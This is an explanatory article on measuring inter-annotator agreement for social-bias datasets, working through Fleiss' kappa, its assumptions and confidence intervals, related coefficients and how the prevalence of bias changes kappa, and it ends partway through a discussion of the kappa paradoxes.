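# Inter-annotator agreement for labelling social-bias text: Fleiss' kappa, the Landis and Koch scale, and majority-vote selection rules

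## How biased language is labelled and why agreement is measured

Social-bias text expresses or implies a stereotype, a prejudice or a demeaning view about a social group. Researchers who study it or build software to detect it use datasets in which each item, such as a sentence or a post, has a label such as "biased" or "not biased". The people who read and label the items are called annotators, and careful annotators often disagree. Dataset builders therefore usually give each item to several annotators, measure how well their labels match, and present the result as a reason to trust the labels.

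Fleiss' kappa compares the agreement annotators reached with the agreement expected if they had assigned labels without regard to the items. The Landis and Koch scale, published in 1977, labels ranges of kappa from "poor" to "almost perfect". A majority-vote selection rule keeps an item in the dataset only if enough annotators gave it the same label. In *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection* (2025), whose reporting is typical, three annotators followed written definitions of bias and stereotype, a majority vote settled their disagreements, and their Fleiss' kappa was described as "substantial".

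### What the labels are for

One use of labelled text is to test language models for stereotypes. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes StereoSet, a widely used test written by workers in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. They received a term such as "girl" or "doctor" and wrote a context for it with three continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that makes no sense. The test compares how a model ranks the three. Annotators for *IndoBias* (2026), a test of language models in Indonesian languages, judge whether a sentence reflects a stereotype or a counter-stereotype in an Indonesian cultural context. If a label is wrong, the test rewards a model for an answer it should penalise.

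Labels are also used to train classifiers, programs that sort new text into the same categories, often to help moderate social media. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse. The most common goal was automation or model development, at 39 datasets.

A set of labels can also be the standard for judging other labels, whether from new annotators or a language model. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus* that human labels are no longer an unquestioned standard, because models now match or exceed human consistency on some tasks.

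### One sentence through the procedure

A viewer might comment "Women are naturally better with small children" under a video about working parents, and an annotator would have to decide whether the comment is sexist. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) built the MuDAS dataset from 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects (Moroccan, Egyptian and Saudi), each labelled "sexist" or "not sexist".

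The prevalence of bias in a dataset, meaning the share of items that are biased, depends partly on how the text is chosen before annotation. Few YouTube comments are sexist, so Bazaid and Zubiaga used a language model to predict which of 77,603 collected comments were sexist, and sampled those more heavily. The model flagged 16.8% of the collection, but flagged comments made up 41.9% of the sample.

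The next step is to write a definition and guidelines. Bazaid and Zubiaga counted a comment as sexist if it belittles women, discriminates against them, reinforces a stereotype about them, or excuses harm to them. Their guidelines illustrate eight types of sexism, including benevolent sexism, which is expressed in a kindly tone. They also list kinds of comment that mention women without being sexist, including praise of women. The comment about small children is hard to place because it resembles both benevolent sexism and praise. Many projects give annotators less guidance. Wang and colleagues found no reported definition for 23 of their 135 datasets.

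Several annotators then label the comment without seeing one another's answers, because otherwise a match might only show that one of them copied. For MuDAS, Bazaid and Zubiaga selected three native speakers of each dialect after three pilot rounds. Suppose two of three annotators call the comment biased and the third does not. The table shows these votes and those for three other invented sentences.

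| Item | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Pairs that agree | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bus was late again." | not biased | not biased | not biased | 3 of 3 | not biased |
| "Women are naturally better with small children." | biased | biased | not biased | 1 of 3 | biased |
| "Old people can't learn new software." | biased | biased | biased | 3 of 3 | biased |
| "My aunt is hopeless with computers." | not biased | biased | not biased | 1 of 3 | not biased |

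The researchers compute an agreement score from such a table. The simplest score is raw agreement, which is the share of annotator pairs that gave an item the same label, averaged over items. For this table, it is the average of 1, 1/3, 1 and 1/3, or about 67%. In MuDAS, all three annotators gave the same label to 65.9% of comments and split two to one on the rest, so raw agreement is about 77%. The Fleiss' kappa for the same votes is 0.532.

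Aggregation combines an item's labels into one. The usual method is to take the majority label, which more than half of the item's annotators chose. Under this rule, the comment about small children is labelled "biased". Wang and colleagues counted 48 datasets that rely on a simple majority, 27 that bring in additional annotators and eight that settle disputes in meetings. More elaborate methods weight each annotator by estimated skill, but Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024) surveyed 591 publications for *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* and found only three datasets that reported using such a method.

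Selection is a separate decision about whether an item stays in the dataset. A rule requiring unanimity would remove the second and fourth rows of the table, although both have a majority label. Nine of the datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues exclude items on which annotators disagreed. Bazaid and Zubiaga kept such items, but they dropped 739 comments because fewer than two of the three annotators confirmed that the comment was in their dialect. A project can therefore select on one question and only aggregate on another. Aggregation and selection overlap when no label wins a majority, as can happen with an even number of annotators or more than two categories. Klie and colleagues note that dataset builders then either discard the item or ask someone else to break the tie.

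The researchers release the dataset last. If they publish only majority labels, the labels won't distinguish the comment about small children from the one about old people and software. Bazaid and Zubiaga released every annotator's label, which Klie and colleagues also recommend.

### Crowd workers and experts

Projects recruit crowd workers through online platforms, usually from a large pool that isn't hand-picked. Experts know the subject, for example through training in linguistics or experience in moderating abuse. Klie and colleagues place contractors between the two because contractors are practised at labelling but need not know the field.

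The choice of annotators affects more than cost. Wang and colleagues observe that a small, hand-picked pool is easier to train towards one reading of the guidelines, while a large crowd may offer a wider range of views. Outsiders often cannot check whether a crowd did so, since 78 of the 135 datasets report nothing about who the annotators were. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers with experience of labelling projects, who regarded experts as the gold standard, though most could not regularly afford them. James is more cautious about experts, because a homogeneous group of them can reach high agreement by sharing the same blind spots.

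It is not always obvious what expertise labelling social-bias text requires. Bazaid and Zubiaga recruited annotators through Prolific, a crowd platform, but required them to be nationals of the country whose dialect they labelled, born there and living there. A Moroccan who meets these criteria arguably knows more about how a remark about women sounds in Morocco than a linguist from elsewhere.

### Why annotators disagree

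Some disagreement comes from carelessness, as when an annotator who is tired or clicking at random marks "The museum opens at ten on Sundays" as biased. Projects check for this by including gold items, whose correct labels are known in advance, and by showing some items twice. In MuDAS, individual annotators labelled between 95.3% and 100% of 450 hidden gold items correctly, and on average gave the same label again to 93.4% of 96 repeated comments. They still disagreed on a third of the dataset, which is more than carelessness is likely to explain. However, the gold items were clear cases, so they do not measure how reliable annotators were on borderline ones.

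Unclear guidelines cause even careful annotators to disagree. For example, "People from the hill towns are wonderful cooks" is a flattering generalisation about a group. If the guidelines define bias as stereotyping but give only insulting examples, one annotator will label the sentence biased and another will not. Adding one line on how to label positive stereotypes can resolve this disagreement. The guidelines for *IndRegBias* (2026), a dataset of comments about Indian regions, classify positive stereotypes as "mild" bias.

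Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, measured how instructions affect agreement. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The group asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful reached a raw agreement of 73.9%. The group given only a short definition of hate speech did no better, at 72.5%, while the group given detailed guidelines reached 93.7%. Many datasets offer only a brief definition, which may therefore do very little to raise agreement.

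Real differences of judgement are harder to remove. "A mother should stay at home while her children are young" strikes one reader as a rule that confines women and another as ordinary family advice. Both understand the sentence and may have studied the guidelines, but they disagree on whether the advice reinforces a stereotype. Within the Moroccan group in MuDAS, one annotator labelled 33.2% of comments sexist and another labelled 55.3%, although both did well on the gold items. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that the two may have different thresholds for calling a comment sexist.

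For *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) had a trained linguist identify why crowd workers had disagreed about the offensiveness of 2,574 tweets. The linguist attributed 1,699 of the disagreements mainly to subjectivity and only 12 to sloppy work. The rest involved ambiguous wording or missing context, such as a "them" that could not be identified. Sloppy work was rare partly because strict quality control had already excluded poor workers. The causes were also hard to tell apart. The linguist assigned more than one to about 40% of the tweets, and a second linguist who checked 200 tweets agreed only moderately with the first.

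The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, reviewed their own disagreements. They had given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers that were different but compatible, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. Much of the disagreement in raw votes may therefore be superficial, at least when the questions are as detailed as these.

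The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. Harvey and colleagues recommend retraining or removing annotators who make errors, and rewriting instructions that leave gaps. They cite earlier research in which managers treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, although this does not fix an unclear task. When annotators differ in judgement, Harvey and colleagues again suggest better instructions, whereas Röttger and colleagues think the response should depend on the purpose of the labels. A company enforcing a content policy needs annotators to apply one view, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs them to apply their own.

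### Reliability, validity and the trouble with raw agreement

Reliability is the degree to which repeating the labelling would give the same labels. Validity is the degree to which the labels capture the intended concept, here bias. Agreement between annotators is evidence of reliability. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as a precondition for showing validity but not a guarantee of it, since two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. If all three annotators believe that women are naturally better with small children, they may well label a comment that says so "not biased", and their agreement will be perfect. No agreement statistic can detect this, because the votes would be the same if the annotators were right.

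Raw agreement is a weak guide even to reliability. Suppose 95% of 1,000 sentences are neutral, and two annotators label every sentence "neutral" without reading it. They agree on all 1,000 and miss all 50 biased sentences. Agreement is also high if each annotator labels a random 5% of the sentences "biased". Both will then choose "neutral" for about 90.25% of the sentences (0.95 × 0.95) and "biased" for another 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), giving an expected raw agreement of 90.5% even though neither has read the sentences. Artstein and Poesio use the same figures to point out that an observed agreement of 90%, which sounds excellent, would be worse than chance in this situation.

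The number of categories also affects raw agreement. Two annotators guessing evenly between two labels agree half the time, and between three labels a third of the time, so a project can raise its raw agreement by using fewer labels. For these reasons, Klie and colleagues advise against raw agreement, especially as the only figure reported. James would keep it as a baseline next to a coefficient that corrects for chance.

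In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, the annotators who reported their personal feelings gave matching labels in 73.9% of pairwise comparisons, but their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.20. Kappa was this low because labels assigned without regard to the posts would have matched about two thirds of the time.

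## How Fleiss' kappa is calculated

Joseph Fleiss published his coefficient in 1971 to measure agreement among more than two people. In his example from psychiatry, 30 patients each received six diagnoses, chosen from five possible ones. *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters* (Moss, 2024) reanalyses this example. The arithmetic is the same when sentences replace patients and bias labels replace diagnoses.

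Artstein and Poesio explain that kappa, like most other agreement coefficients, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest possible gain over chance. When Röttger and colleagues asked annotators for their personal feelings, agreement was about 6.5 percentage points above chance out of a possible 32.6, which gives a kappa of 0.20.

### The formula, step by step

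Let N be the number of items, n the number of annotators who label each item, and nᵢⱼ the number of annotators who put item i in category j. The calculation starts with the agreement on a single item, Pᵢ, which is the share of annotator pairs that gave the item the same label:

Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

The symbol Σⱼ means "add up over all categories". Five annotators form ten pairs. If four of them choose "biased" and one chooses "not biased", the four form six matching pairs and the fifth matches nobody, so agreement on that item is 6/10. The formula gives the same answer, (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 12/20, because it counts every pair twice in both the numerator and the denominator.

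Averaging over items gives P̄, the raw agreement of the previous section:

P̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ Pᵢ

Observed agreement, P̄, is calculated by counting pairs of annotators who agree, although James contrasts Fleiss' kappa with coefficients that compare annotators pairwise. Artstein and Poesio point out that when the same people label every item, P̄ equals the average raw agreement across all pairs of annotators.

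The chance term needs the pooled share of each category, pⱼ. This is the proportion of all labels, from all annotators and all items, that fall in category j:

pⱼ = (1/Nn) Σᵢ nᵢⱼ

Chance agreement, Pₑ, is the sum of the squares of these shares:

Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ²

The shares are squared because Fleiss' kappa treats chance agreement as a match between two independent random draws from all the labels in the dataset. The probability that both draws are "biased" is the share of "biased" labels multiplied by itself, and likewise for every other category. The sum of these squares is the probability that two labels match when neither depends on the item. Chance agreement therefore rises as one label becomes more common. This dependence on prevalence led the statistician Kilem Gwet to propose a different chance term in his coefficient AC1.

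Kappa combines the two results:

κ = (P̄ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

### Ten sentences and five annotators

Suppose five annotators read ten sentences and label each one "biased" or "not biased". The table gives their votes.

| Sentence | Votes for "biased" | Votes for "not biased" | Matching pairs (of 10) | Agreement on the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
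| 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 1.0 |
| All | 25 | 25 | 72 of 100 | mean 0.72 |

On sentence 5, the three annotators who voted "biased" form three matching pairs and the two who voted "not biased" form one, so four of the ten pairs match. The last column sums to 7.2, so mean agreement is 0.72. Of the 50 labels, 25 are "biased" and 25 are "not biased", so each pooled share is 0.5 and chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. Kappa is (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.22 / 0.50 = 0.44.

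This kappa means that the annotators achieved 44% of the possible agreement beyond chance. It does not mean that they agreed on 44% of the sentences, or that 44% of the labels are correct. Landis and Koch call a kappa of this size "moderate".

With only two labels there is a shortcut, which *Rating experiments in forestry* uses for people who mark trees with a 0 or a 1. If s is the number of votes for "biased" on a sentence and p is the pooled share of "biased" labels, then

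κ = 1 − (mean of s(n − s)) / [n(n − 1)p(1 − p)]

The product s(n − s) is the number of pairs of annotators who disagree on a sentence. For the ten sentences it is 0, 0, 4, 4, 6, 6, 4, 4, 0 and 0, with a mean of 2.8. The denominator is 5 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5, so kappa is 1 − 2.8/5 = 0.44, as before. The shortcut uses only the vote counts, so kappa doesn't depend on who cast which vote.

A single vote can noticeably change kappa in a table this small. If one of the two annotators who voted "not biased" on sentence 5 had voted "biased", the split would have been four to one, mean agreement would have been 0.74, and kappa would have risen from 0.44 to 0.48.

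### What zero and negative values mean

Kappa is 1 when the annotators agree on every item and use at least two categories across the items. If they give every item the same label, observed and chance agreement are both 1, so the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined.

A kappa of zero means that pairs of labels on the same item match exactly as often as the pooled shares predict. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) explains that when alpha, a closely related coefficient, is zero, observers either cannot tell the units apart or assign values at random from the overall distribution. Knowing one annotator's label for a sentence would then not help in guessing another's.

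Kappa is negative when pairs of annotators agree less often than the pooled shares predict. Suppose three of the five annotators define bias very broadly and call all ten sentences "biased", while the other two define it very narrowly and call none of them "biased". Every sentence then splits three to two, and agreement on each is 0.4. The pooled shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and kappa is (0.40 − 0.52) / 0.48 = −0.25. Each annotator is consistent, but the sentences cannot be told apart by their votes.

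The lowest kappa that five annotators can get is −0.25. For n annotators the minimum is −1/(n − 1), which occurs when every item has the same non-unanimous split of votes, such as four to one on every sentence. The minimum is −1 for two annotators, −0.5 for three and about −0.05 for twenty. It moves towards zero because some agreement is unavoidable in a larger group. With five annotators and two labels, for example, at least four of the ten pairs must match. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, give the range of Fleiss' kappa as −1 to 1, but only two annotators can reach the lower end.

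Small negative values can occur by chance. If someone randomly reassigned the 50 labels in the table, five to a sentence, kappa would average about −0.02. The average is below zero because Fleiss' chance term is slightly too high when there are few labels.

### The assumptions behind the formula

Fleiss' formula requires the same number of labels for every item. Moss notes that Fleiss himself removed some diagnoses from his psychiatric data to meet this condition. The annotators can differ from item to item, which suits crowd work, but the formula does not apply if one sentence has three labels and the next has five. This happens easily, for instance when a worker drops out or when the project brings in an extra annotator only for disputed items.

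The usual remedy is to leave out every item with a missing label, but this can discard much of the data. If each label has a 10% chance of being missing, only about 59% of items with five annotators will be complete. Zapf and colleagues tested this remedy by deleting labels at random from simulated data. With 10% of the labels missing, Fleiss' kappa was still accurate. With half of them missing, it was about 24% to 26% too low in all three scenarios, whereas the error in Krippendorff's alpha, which can use incomplete items, stayed below 1%. Missing labels in real data may cause larger errors, because annotators may skip the sentences they find hardest, and the simulation only covered labels missing at random.

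The categories must also be unordered, and each annotator must choose exactly one. Fleiss' formula treats a disagreement between "not biased" and "mildly biased" the same as one between "not biased" and "severely biased". Ignoring order can greatly understate agreement. Zapf and colleagues had four pathologists grade 50 breast cancer biopsies on several scales, including a ten-level scale for how fast cells were multiplying. Fleiss' kappa on that scale was 0.20, while Krippendorff's alpha, set to count near misses as smaller disagreements, was 0.81 for the same grades. Datasets that grade the severity of bias have the same problem.

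Fleiss' kappa requires each annotator to give each comment exactly one label, so the standard formula doesn't fit a project where annotators can tick several boxes, such as both "sexist" and "racist". *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* extends Fleiss' kappa to this case. A project can also compute a separate kappa for each box.

Annotators must work independently, because the chance term multiplies one annotator's probability of choosing a label by another's. A table of votes can't show whether they did, because five people who discussed sentence 1 and then chose the same label would produce the same row as five who chose it alone.

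Finally, the formula treats annotators as interchangeable. It pools all their labels, so the chance term would be the same if they had swapped answers. Moss calls such ratings exchangeable and considers this an implicit assumption in most uses of Fleiss' kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* is stricter, holding that the raters should be a random group from a larger population. That would rule out many bias datasets, including MuDAS, in which the same three people labelled every comment in a dialect.

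The strict reading seems unnecessary. Artstein and Poesio reject the related claim that coefficients with a pooled chance term work only if all annotators use the labels at similar rates. They argue that pooling defines chance agreement as the agreement expected between arbitrary annotators, rather than between the particular people who did the labelling. A dataset builder with three fixed annotators can still be interested in arbitrary annotators, since measuring reliability is meant to show whether other people would produce the same labels.

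### Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, a coefficient from 1955, and gives exactly the same result when there are two annotators. Its name wrongly suggests that it extends Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for two annotators. Artstein and Poesio blame the confusion on Fleiss's choice of name, and Zapf and colleagues write "Fleiss' K" to avoid prolonging it. James repeats the mistake by describing Fleiss' kappa as a generalisation of Cohen's, although he adds a few lines later that it is equivalent to Scott's pi.

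Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa use the same raw agreement but calculate chance agreement differently. Scott pooled the two annotators' labels, whereas Cohen kept a separate distribution for each annotator. Artstein and Poesio illustrate this with two people who sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. One person labels 30 utterances as statements, the other labels 40, and they agree on 70 of the 100. Pooling gives shares of 35% and 65%, so chance agreement is 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545 and pi is 0.341. With separate distributions, chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 and kappa is 0.348.

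Cohen's kappa is never lower than pi, and the gap widens as the annotators' label rates diverge. For the two Moroccan annotators in MuDAS who labelled 33.2% and 55.3% of comments sexist, chance agreement is 0.507 with pooled rates, as in pi, and 0.482 with separate rates, as in Cohen's kappa. If they had agreed on 70% of comments, pi would be 0.39 and Cohen's kappa 0.42. This is because Cohen's chance term accounts for part of the disagreement that comes from one annotator using "sexist" more often than the other. If other people are meant to be able to reproduce the labels, that disagreement arguably should count, which favours pooling. When annotators use the labels at similar rates, the two coefficients are almost equal. Moss found the two approaches nearly indistinguishable on the pathologists' grades.

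Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For unordered categories and complete data, Dₒ is 1 − P̄, which is 0.28 for the ten sentences. Dₑ differs slightly from Fleiss' version because Klaus Krippendorff draws the second slip from the bag without putting the first one back. With 25 slips of each kind, the second slip differs from the first with probability 25/49, or 0.510, compared with 0.500 in Fleiss' version. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.28/0.510 = 0.451, a little above the kappa of 0.44.

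Krippendorff's alpha exceeds Fleiss' kappa by (1 − κ) divided by the total number of labels, so the difference shrinks toward zero as a dataset grows. For MuDAS, which has 20,193 labels, the two would differ by about 0.00002. Better reasons to prefer alpha are that it can handle missing labels and ordered categories.

Alpha is not equivalent to Cohen's kappa even for two annotators, unordered categories and no missing labels, a case in which James also calls them "mathematically equivalent". For Artstein and Poesio's 100 utterances, pi is 0.341, alpha is 0.344 and Cohen's kappa is 0.348. With 100 times as many utterances in the same proportions, alpha would fall to 0.341 and match pi, while Cohen's kappa would stay at 0.348. As the number of utterances grows, alpha approaches pi, which equals Cohen's kappa only if the two annotators use each label as often as each other. The difference is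 small in this example, but anyone who tries to reproduce a published score needs to know which coefficient the software computed.

These coefficients all count agreeing pairs of labels. Hubert's kappa is stricter and counts an item as agreed only if every annotator gave it the same label. Four of the ten sentences are unanimous, and five labels drawn at random from the pool would all match with probability 0.5⁵ + 0.5⁵, or about 0.06, so Hubert's kappa is 0.36. On Fleiss's psychiatric data, where only five of the 30 patients had unanimous diagnoses, Moss obtained 0.17 for Hubert's kappa and 0.43 for Fleiss' kappa.

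### How precise a kappa is

Ten other sentences from the same source would have produced a different kappa. A confidence interval shows how much kappa might plausibly vary between such samples. If the sampling were repeated many times, 95% of the 95% intervals should contain the true value, which here is the kappa that the annotators would get on the whole collection from which the sentences came.

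Gwet (2020), in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, derived a formula for the purpose. It begins by giving each item a kappa of its own, (Pᵢ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ). In the example this is 1 for the four unanimous sentences, 0.2 for the four that split four to one, and −0.2 for the two that split three to two. The next step adjusts each of these values for the item's own influence on chance agreement, by subtracting

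2(1 − κ)(Pₑ|ᵢ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₑ|ᵢ is the average pooled share of the labels that the item received. An item whose annotators chose mostly common labels has a high Pₑ|ᵢ. In the example both labels are equally common, so the adjustment is zero for every sentence.

The standard error depends on how widely the ten values scatter around 0.44. Their squared distances from 0.44 add up to 2.304. Dividing by N(N − 1), or 90, gives a variance of 0.0256, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.16. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 0.13 to 0.75. For so few items, Gwet recommends a somewhat larger multiplier from Student's t distribution, which widens the interval to between 0.08 and 0.80. The annotators' agreement could therefore be anywhere from barely better than chance to very high.

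Many published confidence intervals are too narrow because they use a standard error formula that is valid only if the true kappa is zero. Fleiss and two colleagues published this formula in 1979 to correct the one he had given in 1971. Gwet reports that researchers nevertheless use it for confidence intervals, and that widely used software such as SPSS has contributed to this practice. For the ten sentences, the 1979 formula gives a standard error of 0.10 and an interval from 0.24 to 0.64.

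Gwet tested both formulas on an artificial population of 3,500 items, which seven raters had sorted into five categories with a true kappa of 0.56. He drew 100,000 samples at each of several sizes and counted how often the 95% intervals contained the true kappa. With samples of ten items, the intervals from the 1979 formula contained it 60.1% of the time and those from the new formula 93.0%. With samples of 50, the figures were 55.8% and 94.9%.

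The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no variance formula. As Zapf and colleagues describe it, each bootstrap sample consists of N items drawn at random from the dataset with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. Each item keeps all its labels. Kappa is computed for each of 1,000 or more samples, and the middle 95% of the sorted results form the interval. One sample from the table might include sentences 1 and 10 twice and miss sentences 2 and 7, which gives a kappa of 0.52. Over a very large number of samples, the interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.72, close to the one from Gwet's formula.

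In 81 simulated scenarios, Zapf and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contained the true value nearly as often as they should, while intervals from the 1979 formula usually contained it much less often. The bootstrap did better with 200 items than with 50, the smallest number they simulated, so an interval from ten sentences deserves little trust. They also tested Krippendorff's bootstrap for alpha, which draws pairs of labels instead of whole items and keeps expected disagreement fixed. It did much worse, and on datasets of 100 items its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) also finds substantial problems with the usual intervals for alpha in small samples. It recommends the jackknife, which recalculates the coefficient repeatedly, leaving out a different part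 of the data each time.

Labelling more items is the surest way to narrow the interval. If 1,000 sentences had the same mixture of votes as the ten in the table, kappa would still be 0.44, but Gwet's formula would give an interval from 0.41 to 0.47. For Fleiss's 30 patients, Moss calculated an interval from 0.31 to 0.54. When the same people label every item, the interval covers only chance variation in which items they received, not how much kappa would change if five other people labelled the same sentences. For social-bias text, the uncertainty from the choice of people may be larger.

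### Better than chance is a low bar

Some papers report a p-value next to kappa and often call the agreement "statistically significant". The p-value comes from a test of whether the true kappa could be zero, which is the only use for which the 1979 formula is valid. For the ten sentences, 0.44 is 4.4 standard errors above zero. If the annotators had labelled at random, choosing each label half the time, kappa would reach 0.44 in fewer than one table in 1,000. There is therefore little doubt that they were responding to something in the sentences, even though the interval for kappa runs from 0.08 to 0.80.

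In a large dataset, almost any kappa above zero will be statistically significant. With two labels, the 1979 formula gives a standard error of the square root of 2 / [N × n(n − 1)], whatever the share of biased items. Röttger and colleagues had 20 annotators in each group and 200 posts, so the standard error was about 0.005. Their kappa of 0.20 was therefore 39 standard errors above zero, although the annotators had achieved only a fifth of the possible agreement beyond chance. James prefers confidence intervals to p-values because a p-value does not measure the size of the agreement or the precision of the estimate.

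Zapf and colleagues explain that the interval's lower limit must be above zero to show that agreement is better than chance, and above any higher standard to show that agreement exceeds that standard. If a project had decided in advance that its labels needed a kappa of at least 0.40, the ten sentences would not be enough to show that it had succeeded, because their lower limit is 0.08. A thousand sentences with the same mixture of votes would be enough, because their lower limit would be 0.41.

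## Why the same annotators can get a high or a low kappa

The share of biased sentences in a collection can change kappa even when the annotators are equally accurate and their raw agreement stays the same. If a team moves from a collection in which half the sentences are biased to one in which 5% are, its kappa can fall from 0.64 to 0.25. A project that requires a kappa of at least 0.40 can therefore pass or fail because of the sentences it uses.

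### How prevalence changes kappa

Suppose every annotator labels 90% of biased sentences and 90% of neutral ones correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or when both are wrong, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Raw agreement is therefore 0.82 whatever the proportion of biased sentences (the prevalence). Gwet proves in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* that prevalence has no effect on raw agreement whenever annotators are equally accurate on both kinds of item.

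Chance agreement does depend on the mixture. If b is the prevalence of bias, annotators give the label "biased" to nine tenths of the biased sentences and, by mistake, to one tenth of the rest. The pooled share of "biased" labels is

p = 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.8b

At a prevalence of 5%, p is 0.14 and chance agreement is 0.14² + 0.86² = 0.759. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.759) / (1 − 0.759), or 0.25.

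| Prevalence of bias | Share of "biased" labels | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.82 | 0.500 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.82 | 0.705 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 14% | 0.82 | 0.759 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 10.8% | 0.82 | 0.807 | 0.07 |

The general formula shows where the loss comes from. If a is the annotators' accuracy, two of them disagree on a sentence with probability 2a(1 − a), and two labels drawn from the pool differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Kappa is one minus the ratio of these, and substituting for p gives

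κ = (2a − 1)²b(1 − b) / [(2a − 1)²b(1 − b) + a(1 − a)]

Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives the same result in a slightly different form. The term (2a − 1)²b(1 − b) is the variation in the labels that comes from real differences between sentences, and a(1 − a) is the variation from annotators' errors. With 90% accuracy (a = 0.9), the error term is always 0.09. The other term is 0.16 when half the sentences are biased (b = 0.5) but only 0.03 when 5% are (b = 0.05), because a nearly uniform collection has little real variation. *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* (Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens, 2015) therefore recommends reading kappa as the fraction of all variation in the labels that comes from real differences between items.

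Moderate imbalance between categories lowers kappa only slightly. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* gives an example with 90% agreement, in which kappa is 0.80 when the agreements are split equally between two categories and 0.76 when one category has 2.6 times as many as the other. Kappa falls steeply at the extremes. For raters who are 95% accurate, Erdmann and colleagues calculate that kappa can range from 0 to 0.81 depending on prevalence, and is 0.14 when 1% of cases are positive.

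Real annotators are seldom equally good at recognising biased and neutral sentences, so raw agreement also changes with prevalence. If they recognise 70% of biased sentences and 95% of neutral ones, reducing the share of biased sentences from 50% to 5% raises raw agreement from 74% to 89% but lowers kappa from 0.45 to 0.27. A team that tracked only one of these figures would wrongly conclude that its annotators had become better or worse.

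When bias is rare, kappa falls mainly because annotators flag neutral sentences as biased. Among 1,000 sentences of which 50 are biased, an annotator with 90% accuracy correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. About two thirds of the "biased" labels are mistakes, and since mistakes are independent, a second annotator will repeat few of them. Catching all 50 biased sentences would raise kappa only from 0.25 to 0.31, whereas if the annotators instead stopped flagging neutral sentences, it would rise to 0.90. A project with a low kappa on a rare kind of bias should probably start by reviewing the neutral sentences that at least one annotator flagged.

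Prevalence also matters when researchers deliberately collect extra biased text. Bland warns that kappa will be higher in a sample with more of the rare category than in the population. In an example from Erdmann and colleagues, a test for a chest sign with a kappa of 0.50 at 10% prevalence would have a kappa of 0.10 at 1%. In MuDAS, 16.8% of comments were flagged before sampling and 41.9% after. If these had been the true rates of sexism, the annotators with 90% accuracy would have had a kappa of 0.50 on the original collection and 0.63 on the sample.

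Researchers disagree about whether to balance the categories in a sample. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* advises balancing them, whereas Erdmann and colleagues insist on a random sample from the population of interest. Both approaches make sense, but for different purposes. A balanced sample works well for comparing two sets of guidelines. A kappa from an enriched dataset describes agreement on that dataset, but not how well the same annotators would agree on an ordinary stream of comments.

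### The kappa paradoxes and the reply to them

High raw agreement can accompany a low kappa. This is one of two "paradoxes" of kappa that, according to Xie's *Agree or Disagree?*, became well known through two papers Feinstein and Cicchetti published in 1990. In an extreme example from Gwet, two raters decide whether each of 125 people has some trait. Both find it in 118 people, and they disagree about the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but the agreement expected by chance is 94.6%, so kappa is −0.03.

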